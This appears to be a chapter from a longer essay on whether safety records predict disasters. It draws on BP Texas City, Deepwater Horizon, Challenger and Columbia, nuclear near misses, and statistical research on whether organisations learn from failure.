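Injury rates are an even worse guide to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and large releases. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit that made petrol components at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep, while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The excess flowed into a drum that vented into the open air (US Department of Energy, 2007), and liquid and vapour spread across the ground. The explosions and fires killed 15 people in and around temporary trailers close to the unit, and injured more than 170.

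The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that managers had received warnings for years. When BP's head of refining visited in July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" recordable injury rate, but other measures were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In March 2004, a furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire after the refinery had ignored an inspector's recommendation to examine the piping. That September, hot water and steam killed two workers.

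In late 2004 the refinery's leader commissioned a survey of 1,080 employees, which found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a major accident. BP's executives considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved.

A business plan dated 15 March 2005 warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

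At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. One member, Frank Bowman, had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, told Congress that BP had greatly improved personal safety but had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, which gave it a "false sense of confidence". BP did collect some relevant figures, such as losses of containment, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident.

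BP was not alone in relying on injury rates. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) said it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety regulator, also focused its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

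Investigators who start from an explosion will nearly always find warnings. Many old refineries have overdue repairs and worried staff, and most of them don't explode, so we can't learn from Texas City alone how often such warnings are right. But this one case is enough to show that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a catastrophe, because the refinery had its best rate ever while its own staff feared one.

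BP's success in preventing minor injuries didn't carry over to preventing explosions, even at the same refinery under the same managers. Using an institution's record on one danger to predict how it will handle another should be at least as hard when the two dangers are less alike than these.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was using the rig Deepwater Horizon, owned by the contractor Transocean, to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, managers from both companies flew out to the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

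That same day, the crew was testing whether the cement at the bottom of the well had sealed it. They reduced the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again, which would mean oil or gas was getting in. It did rise, but the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and went ahead with replacing the heavy drilling fluid that was holding the oil and gas back. The well blew out that evening. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The disaster led to major changes in US offshore regulation.

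The seven-year safety record was evidence that the rig's crew took care over ordinary hazards. But it gave almost no information about how well they could interpret a confusing pressure test, because misreading a test injures no one unless the well blows out.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster hardly affected the injury rate of the rig's owner, Transocean, although nine of the dead were its employees. In spring 2011, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, citing its total recordable incident rate (TRIR). In a company of about 18,000 full-time workers, nine deaths add only about 0.05 to the rate, so a small reduction in cuts and sprains can more than offset their effect.

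### Who reports and who counts

All of these figures also depend on people reporting injuries. British researchers have compared employers' legally required reports with a survey of households. According to Cooper's *Take with a large pinch of salt*, such comparisons suggest that workers don't report 57–80% of incidents, and that employers pass on to the regulator only about half of those they should. Some employers also describe injuries as milder than they were. A British government study found that a quarter of the injuries reported as less serious were actually major, whereas only 10% of those reported as major were less serious. Some of this is probably confusion about the rules, but a manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate has a reason to record medical treatment as first aid.

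According to its own business plan from March 2005, the Texas City refinery was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". The CSB found eight earlier incidents involving the same venting system. Three weren't in any BP database, and the refinery had investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't check the computer records that showed it.

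A company's injury figures may not include contractors. Under US rules, an employer records injuries to the people it supervises from day to day, so injuries to a contractor's crew normally go in the contractor's log. All 15 people who died at Texas City worked for contractors, so their deaths didn't count towards the refinery's official injury rate. None of the 11 who died on Deepwater Horizon worked for BP. A company can lower its injury rate without making anyone safer by hiring another firm to do its most dangerous work.

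Under-reporting can make an honest institution look worse than a dishonest one. Suppose two refineries each have ten recordable injuries in a million hours worked. The first reports all ten and has a TRIR of 2.0. The second reports five and has a TRIR of 1.0, so a buyer comparing the rates would choose the second. If the second refinery then cuts its injuries to eight and reports them all, its rate rises from 1.0 to 1.6 even though it has become safer and more honest.

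The mining data may contain an example of this. Yorio and colleagues found that in the year after a fatal accident, mines reported 67% more near misses but no significant increase in injuries. The death may have led people to report incidents they would previously have ignored. That is more likely than a large increase in danger, which would probably have raised injuries too.

An assessor can partly correct for underreporting by checking figures that are harder to hide, such as deaths or hospital records. Comparing near misses with injuries also helps. A company that records several injuries but no near misses is probably not looking for near misses.

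### Measuring safeguards

The Baker Panel recommended that BP use leading as well as lagging indicators for process safety. Leading indicators include counts of overdue inspections, alarms that don't work and repairs a refinery has promised but not made. Texas City already had such figures. At the end of 2004, it had completed only 33% of the actions it had agreed to take after process-safety incidents. The US oil industry later agreed on a common set of process-safety indicators, including leaks, activations of emergency systems and overdue maintenance. The CSB listed developing safety indicators among the main advances since the explosion, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

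There is some evidence that leading indicators predict accidents. Yorio and colleagues cite a study that surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations about the priority given to safety. Their answers predicted incidents over the following year. But incidents in the previous year also predicted the answers, so workers may partly have been describing accidents they had already seen.

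Leading indicators are hard to compare between companies because each company chooses its own and measures them differently. They can also reward paperwork, since a firm can hold and count daily safety meetings without fixing anything.

To address the first problem, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, proposed a standard score based on what an observer sees at a worksite:

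1. The observer lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, the level above which a death or serious injury is the most likely result of contact. An 80 kg roofer falling 1.9 metres has about that much.
2. For each hazard, the observer looks for a safeguard that targets it, works when properly used, and still works if somebody makes a mistake. A barrier can qualify, but training and warning signs can't.
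3. The score is the percentage of these hazards that have such a safeguard.

In one example, a crew used a crane to lift a shelter over a pipe. The observer found nine high-energy hazards, including power lines, traffic and the suspended load. Five had adequate safeguards, so the score was 5/9, or 56%. Nine hazards are too few for a precise score, but the observer can collect more data the next day, whereas a small firm may wait years for its next injury. It is harder to test whether sites with higher scores go on to have fewer deaths.

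### Scoring how close an accident came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, has a method for learning from accidents that almost happened. Since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close individual events came to damaging a reactor's core:

1. Engineers select a potentially serious event from the reports that plants must file, such as a loss of power or a broken pump.
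2. They enter the event in a computer model of the plant and mark the equipment that failed. Everything else keeps its normal probability of failure.
3. The model gives the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and allowed core damage.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

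Ordinary safety records count accidents, so they miss events that only raised the risk of one. In August 2020 a severe windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa from the electricity grid for about a day. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the plant had to rely on diesel generators to power its pumps. The generators worked, although storm debris clogged a filter in the system that cooled them. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 8 in 10,000, just below its threshold for a significant accident precursor.

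Scores like this let regulators learn more from a record without accidents. If ten independent events each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the chance of at least one accident was about 1%. A rise in the number or severity of such events can therefore alert a regulator years before an accident, provided that plants report them and the model is right. If the model leaves out a way for several safeguards to fail together, the scores will be too low.

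Nuclear engineers can build these models because they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and a fairly good understanding of how a reactor core overheats. For a novel technological risk, analysts may have neither. They could still record near misses, but one analyst might put the chance that an event would have led to an accident at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million, and they would have no history of failures to check which was closer.

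## Do organisations that have failed learn, or do they fail again?

A past failure can make another more or less likely, depending on how the organisation responds. If a roofing firm keeps the same careless supervisor after a worker falls to their death, another fall is more likely there than elsewhere. If it replaces the supervisor and starts checking every harness each morning, it may become safer than a rival that has never had an accident. The earlier calculations of how much a failure should raise the forecast risk of another assumed that institutions don't change, so they allowed only for the first possibility. Researchers have used decades of records from airlines, railways, mines and rocket launches to find out which outcome is more common.

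### Studies that found learning

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines with more of these events in the previous three years had a lower rate afterwards, on average, after allowing for each airline's size, age and profits. The effect was small. One more event in the previous year was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of about 4.

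The variety of causes mattered more. Airlines whose past events were one standard deviation more varied in cause later had about 0.9 to 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, depending on how the researchers measured variety. For example, an airline executive told them that one of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane, and that within a year a maintenance crew had forgotten to put covers back on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents looked unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that staff had rushed in both cases because the company put so much weight on leaving on time.

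Airlines generally didn't learn to avoid an error by repeating it. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types and found that more past errors of one type led to fewer of that type later only in events with a single cause. Airlines whose past events had been more severe also had higher event rates later, which suggests that some of their problems persisted.

Over longer periods, an airline's past accident rate was a poor guide to its later one. The same article reproduces rates for large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. In the late 1950s, Alaska Airlines had the highest rate listed, 95.5 accidents per million departures, and Braniff had the lowest, 7.9. By 1981–86, Alaska's rate was 3.3, below Braniff's 4.0. Across the 11 airlines with full records, the correlation between the rates for 1966–70 and 1971–75 is 0.43, but between 1971–75 and 1976–82 it is about −0.1. This is probably partly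 because accidents became rarer, so chance accounted for more of the difference between airlines.

Studies of other industries also found that organisations learn from failure, though not always their own. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when the rate was far from that level. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined fatal accidents in US coal mining from 1983 to 2006 and found that companies became better at preventing disasters after their own disasters and after those of other companies.

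The best-known result comes from Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's study of more than 4,600 space launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426, or about 9%, failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Organisations kept 89% of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

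According to Desai, a failure makes managers search for solutions. When the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulation in 2002 but came home safely, NASA did little. After Columbia lost a piece of the same insulation and broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

Researchers who observe organisations from the inside have been much less optimistic. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations handle mistakes, asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said that 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy, which gives staff a reason to hide failures. Edmondson and Anita Tucker also studied hospital nurses and concluded that hospitals weren't learning from the problems their staff met every day.

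### How a regression can find learning that isn't there

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argued that a statistical error may explain part of this disagreement. Many of the studies that find learning use some version of this equation:

chance of failure = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far)

If c is negative, each past failure appears to make the next one less likely, and researchers interpret this as learning.

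To test the method, Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. The simulation included no learning, so b and c should both have been about zero. In their main example, which had six failures, the regression instead estimated that each failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points and that each success raised it slightly. Both estimates were statistically significant, even though a 1% risk can't fall by 3.1 points.

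A shorter record shows how this happens. Suppose a rocket company makes eight launches, and the fourth and eighth fail.

| Launch | Successes so far | Failures so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |

Bennett and Snyder divide such a record into runs of attempts with the same number of earlier failures. Launches 1 to 4 are one run and launches 5 to 8 are another. Every run ends in a failure, because the next run starts only after one. The exception is the last run, if the record stops before another failure. Within each run, the failure therefore comes when the company has the most successes behind it, so successes appear in the regression to make failure more likely.

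However, the company's overall failure rate isn't rising. To fit the data, the regression therefore has to offset the supposed harm from successes by estimating that each failure makes the next one less likely. Launches 4 and 5 show the effect most clearly. Both follow three successes, but launch 4 fails, while launch 5, which also follows that failure, succeeds. The company seems to have learned from launch 4, although the same pattern would appear if every result had been decided by chance.

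Second, the usual test of statistical significance is too lenient for this equation. It assumes that the effect of each chance event fades, but in a running total the effect is permanent, which econometricians call the unit root problem. When there is no real effect, a result should pass about 5% of the time, but in the simulated data it passed closer to half the time.

The launch study is the most exposed to this flaw, since Bennett and Snyder list it among those that used running totals of both successes and failures. The railroad study predicted accident costs from the logarithms of past operations and accidents, which may reduce the problem. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the last three years of events, and Bennett and Snyder recommend a fixed window like this as one remedy. Their finding is probably safer, although an airline that has had three unlucky years will usually do better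 afterwards even if it changes nothing.

Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino's study of heart surgeons, which is on Bennett and Snyder's list, found that a surgeon's own past failures predicted worse results later, while past successes predicted better ones. The flaw can't easily explain this, because it biases estimates toward showing learning from failure.

### What happened after a failed liver transplant

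Bennett and Snyder then tried the equation on records of US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died the same day or the next. At the 99 centres that opened during this period, about 1.2% of transplants failed by this definition. Under the usual equation, each failure appeared to cut the next patient's risk by about 0.18 percentage points. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

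Bennett and Snyder then ran a simpler test on about 111,600 transplants at 154 centres, looking only at whether the centre's previous transplant had failed rather than adding up all its past deaths. If it had failed, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.8 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly 70% over the usual risk. The estimate is imprecise, and they put the risk after a death at between 1% and 2.5%. The next patient was also more likely to die within a week, but there was no clear difference in deaths within a month or a year. Failures further back, up to ten transplants earlier, were generally not associated with the result.

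This is evidence against fast learning, but weaker evidence against slow learning. The average gap between transplants was about nine days, so ten transplants cover only about three months. If a centre took a year to investigate a death and change its procedures, this test would miss the improvement. Two deaths close together may also share a temporary cause, such as an exhausted surgical team. Bennett and Snyder themselves say their results don't show that organisations never learn from failure.

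Their criticism has since gained support. Strategy Science (2026), which published the article, gave it the journal's 2026 best paper award. The award committee wrote that large statistical studies without the suggested remedies are less informative here than qualitative ones, and that the flaw may also affect research on how companies learn from mergers and alliances. Reanalysing the same 4,600 launches with a fixed window would test the launch result more directly.

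### What decides whether lessons last

Newer studies have asked which failures organisations learn from. In *Learning from Failures*, Anand and Mukherjee (2024) studied product recalls by more than 100 US makers of drugs and medical devices between 2000 and 2016. They divided the recalls into slip-ups, where a company knew what to do but didn't do it, and knowledge gaps, where it didn't know. Gaskell's *How We Learn From Failure Defines Innovation* reports that the companies learned more from knowledge gaps. A plausible reason is that a company gets no new information from breaking a rule it already knew. If a roofer falls because a new type of anchor had an unknown defect, the firm is likely to stop using that anchor, but if the roofer falls because nobody enforced the use of harnesses, the firm's next roofer is probably still in danger.

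An organisation also has to remember what it learned. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) found that neither luck nor learning alone could explain how long people's runs of failures lasted. In its model, people improve each part of a project by trying something new or by reusing the best version from their last few attempts. If they look back over too few attempts, they lose their good versions and stop improving, even though they still draw on experience.

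Staff turnover can have the same effect. Film crews are an extreme case, because they usually split up before anyone knows whether the film made money. Muthulingam and Rajaram analysed 2,091 films released in the United States between 1999 and 2018 in *The Role of Success and Failure in Fluid Teams*. Teams whose key members had a history of flops tended to make less profitable films, according to UCLA Anderson Review. *Why Movie Production Teams Do Not Learn From Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes two other explanations from the same review, that people blame a flop on outside events or on each other, and that the industry has no equivalent of an air accident investigation. But people with several flops may be less talented or get offered worse scripts, so this evidence doesn't establish that they failed to learn.

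Even organisations that respond well to a failure may not keep it up. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a drug withdrawal for safety reasons. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that after an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Over time, this caution faded. The researchers blamed staff turnover, new executives, reorganisations, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without serious errors. But patents and trials measure a company's attention rather than its safety, and a company might reasonably test less once it has fixed the problem.

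The evidence is less clear on whether organisations learn more from worse failures. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis summarise earlier research as showing that more severe failures give organisations more motivation to learn. Yet in the airline data, severe events predicted more events later, except among airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Both findings could be true, because a fatal crash gives an airline a strong reason to reform but may also be a sign that it already had deeper problems than its rivals.

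Outside investigators may matter more than any of these. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, returned to US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001 and found that the railroads learned more from each other's accidents than from their own, mainly through outside agencies' recommendations and new regulations. Similarly, in the airline study, the large airlines' accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps because of better technology and regulation, while the variety of their own accidents made no difference. If most learning happens this way, an accident at one railroad should lower the forecast accident rate for its competitors too, with no larger reduction for the railroad that had the accident.

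An investigation can identify a danger correctly, but the danger remains if nobody follows the recommendations. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters for the Howard Center, looked at US rail safety reforms that accident investigators had recommended repeatedly, in some cases for decades. They found a recurring cycle in which the industry opposed the reforms, the Federal Railroad Administration failed to act and Congress gave in. The three large freight railroads in the story didn't dispute its findings. The reporters chose reforms that had stalled, so their work doesn't show how often recommendations succeed.

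### What a past failure says about the same danger

In the earlier example, capable institutions mishandle 20% of episodes and incapable ones mishandle 60%. After one failure, an institution is 75% likely to be incapable, so the forecast chance that it will mishandle the next episode rises from 40% to 50%.

If a failure has a chance r of leading an incapable institution to reform and become capable, the forecast of another failure falls from 50% to 50% − (r × 30%). If r is one in three, the forecast is 40%, the same as for an institution with no record. If r is one in two, it is 35%, which is lower than for an institution with no record. For the forecast to be lower than the 33% for an institution that handled its only episode well, r must be more than 56%.

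Reforms can also lapse. Suppose r is one in two and, among the reformed institutions, 11% of those still reformed lapse each year. The 11% is only an illustration, because it is the rate at which launch organisations seemed to lose what they had learned from failures in the study most exposed to Bennett and Snyder's criticism. After six years, about half of the reformed institutions would be incapable again, and the forecast would be about 43%, slightly worse than for an institution with no record. A failure can therefore be a good sign about an institution at first and become a bad sign as the years pass.

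Nobody has measured r for institutions in general, and the studies disagree too much to give a typical value. It is safer to start by assuming that a failure is a modestly bad sign, because there is a serious objection to the best evidence for learning and the liver data lean towards persistence. An assessor should change that view only if there is specific evidence that the institution removed the cause. A new safety policy is weak evidence, since an institution can write one in a week. Completed repairs are much stronger evidence, especially if an outside inspector has checked them and the people who understood the failure still work there. The Texas City refinery had not completed most of the safety actions it promised, so the fire and deaths there in 2004 were a bad sign for its safety in 2005.

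## When does a long run without disaster mislead?

An organisation that has never had a disaster may be safe or just lucky. NASA flew the space shuttle 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 and brought every crew home. On the 25th flight, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The cause was a fault that NASA had known about for years. Two solid-fuel boosters, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol, helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup for the first, and a layer of putty was meant to shield both from the heat.

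The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the fault's history. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. But in a 1977 pressure test the joints bent open instead of closing. A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and NASA kept it anyway. On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas eroded one O-ring by 0.053 inches, and nobody raised this at the review before the third flight.

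In December 1982, NASA accepted that the backup ring might not work once a joint had opened. This broke the programme's rule on backups, so managers waived it. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, and reviewers accepted this margin of about 5%.

In April 1985, a booster's primary ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed, so only the backup ring held the gas in. The manager in charge of the boosters imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until the problem was under control, and then waived it for each of the next six flights.

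The Commission's flight-by-flight table lists damage, heating or escaped soot at a booster joint on 14 of the 24 flights. These included two of the first nine flights and 12 of the next 15, though the boosters from one of the first nine sank before anyone could inspect them. None of the 24 flights ended in disaster, even though the boosters were getting worse. They were getting worse partly because of a safety check in which technicians pumped gas between the rings to test for leaks. When they raised the pressure to make the test more reliable, the test gas blew holes in the putty that let hot gas through in flight.

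Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would stiffen the O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F. Managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with joint damage, but they left out the flights without damage. Across all 24 flights, joints were damaged on all four at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

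### What 24 safe flights could show

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches.

By the rule of three, 24 safe flights couldn't rule out a loss rate of one in eight. Supporting the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. The record also gave little reason to prefer one estimate over the other. NASA had a 79% chance of 24 safe flights if the risk was 1 in 100, and an almost 100% chance if it was 1 in 100,000. Someone who began by thinking the estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' estimate.

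NASA could have drawn on the larger record of solid-fuel rockets. The launch range's safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were assuming that the shuttle was safe because it had to be. Fouchier had better grounds for rejecting the general accident data on laboratories, since he could at least point to specific safeguards.

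Officials also treated damage as evidence of safety. On one flight, gas eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests showed that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

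Feynman found similar slippage in the standards for the shuttle's main engines, but he rated NASA's checking of the flight software "of the highest quality". An independent group tested the code as a hostile customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. The boosters and the software belonged to the same agency and had the same record of 24 safe flights, so an outsider couldn't have told from that record which of them to worry about.

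### The second accident

NASA stopped flying for 32 months. It redesigned the joints, moved control of the programme to its headquarters and set up a new safety office, though without the direct authority the Commission had recommended. Then it flew 87 missions without losing a crew. In September 2001, a senior NASA official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen more than fivefold and praised a "record of success". On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. Even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been 42%.

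The space shuttle Columbia was destroyed after insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that the practices behind the Challenger disaster, including schedule pressure and a "silent safety program", "had returned to NASA". Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures, but NASA had never tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing. After Atlantis lost a large piece in October 2002, managers set a deadline for fixing the problem, then moved it to after Columbia's flight.

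After the Challenger accident, NASA fixed the joints between booster segments, and they never destroyed another shuttle. But its reforms to how it dealt with known faults had lapsed by the time Columbia was lost in 2003, as reforms after a failure often do. Over the previous decade the programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power, and staff cuts had weakened supervision of contractors. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

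The shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, a rate of about 1 in 68. With so few losses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2% to 5%, and easily includes the engineers' estimate. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

### How a known fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process behind the Challenger disaster, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents.

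In that chapter, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explains that the first damage violated the design, but engineers calculated that the shuttle could tolerate it. That decision set a precedent. When the same damage happened again, they counted it as within their experience, and when worse damage happened, they widened that range of experience to include it. The Board compares the range to "an elastic waistband".

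Feynman had compared flying after such incidents to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. The Board thought this was unfair, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that they might die. NASA's staff mostly didn't think they were gambling, because they assessed each incident separately, several normal flights often followed a bad one, and permanent fixes were on the way. Feynman's statistical point still holds, regardless of what the staff believed.

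We should be careful about using Vaughan's idea to predict disasters. She developed it by studying an accident, and plenty of organisations live with known faults for decades without having one. NASA itself grounded the shuttle, sometimes for months, over damaged wiring and cracked parts. A loosened safety limit is a more useful warning sign than a known fault. If an organisation sets a maximum for acceptable damage, exceeds it and then raises it without learning why the damage was worse than expected, its later successes are weak evidence of safety.

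Experiments suggest that people make this mistake easily. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a manager whose project succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

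In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Some of this extra risk-taking could be sensible, since a near miss can show that a backup works. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely, so they weren't simply learning from the evidence.

People take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer if they see it as one that almost happened, according to later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Leaders can encourage the second view. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA catalogued and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

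### Nuclear weapons and the normal accidents debate

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters indefinitely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems it can't. A system is "interactively complex" if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and "tightly coupled" if trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the staff are. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

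Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which seemed to have avoided this problem. They found leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation. The Columbia investigators later judged NASA against similar principles and concluded that it fell short.

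Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This looked like a hard case for Perrow, since the system was complex and fast but had never started an accidental war. Sagan searched military records for near misses and found many:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The alarm spread to a base in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring set off the wrong signal and sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.
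- In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station in Greenland. It had been flying there to check on the station, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If a bomb had exploded, they might have thought that one had begun.
- In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on warning screens as a real Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980.

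Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. The Greenland crash is the best evidence for it, because the bomber, which was a safeguard, created a danger that the radar alone did not.

Supporters of the high-reliability view can answer that the checks worked. Staff compared each false warning with other sensors, found no missiles and stood down. La Porte and Rochlin also objected that they had described how some organisations achieve very good records, and had never claimed that accidents were impossible. On this view, the military prevented accidental nuclear war, and the near misses show how it did so. Perrow and Sagan attribute much of this to luck, such as an officer reaching the runway in time.

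The absence of an accidental nuclear war is not enough to show that institutions have kept the risk low. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. For 77 years without such a war, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of 3/77, or about 4% a year. If the risk had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without an accidental nuclear war.

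The two sides differ over how likely each near miss was to end in war. Suppose there were ten serious false alarms, each with a 1% chance of starting a war. The total risk was then nearly 10%. If each chance was 1 in 10,000, the total was about 0.1%. Peace was likely in both cases, so the fact that it lasted does little to show which estimate is right. Unlike reactor engineers, analysts of these alarms have no failure rates to work from, least of all for the decisions of a president woken at night with a few minutes to respond.

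The list of near misses is also incomplete. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, notes that governments often play down nuclear weapons accidents or withhold the details, which makes it harder for their own organisations to learn from them. The United States has been more open about some cases, such as a 2007 flight in which an Air Force crew unknowingly carried six nuclear warheads across the country. The Air Force changed its procedures afterwards.

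### Records that only survivors can keep

Some records look too good because the worst cases have disappeared from them. Suppose 10% of roofing firms have a serious accident each year, and half of those firms close as a result. Of every 100 firms, 95 remain, and only five of these have had an accident. A buyer who looks only at the remaining firms will put the accident rate at 5.3% instead of 10%.

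If P is the chance of a disaster and Q is the chance of surviving one, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The smaller Q is, the more the survivors underestimate the danger.

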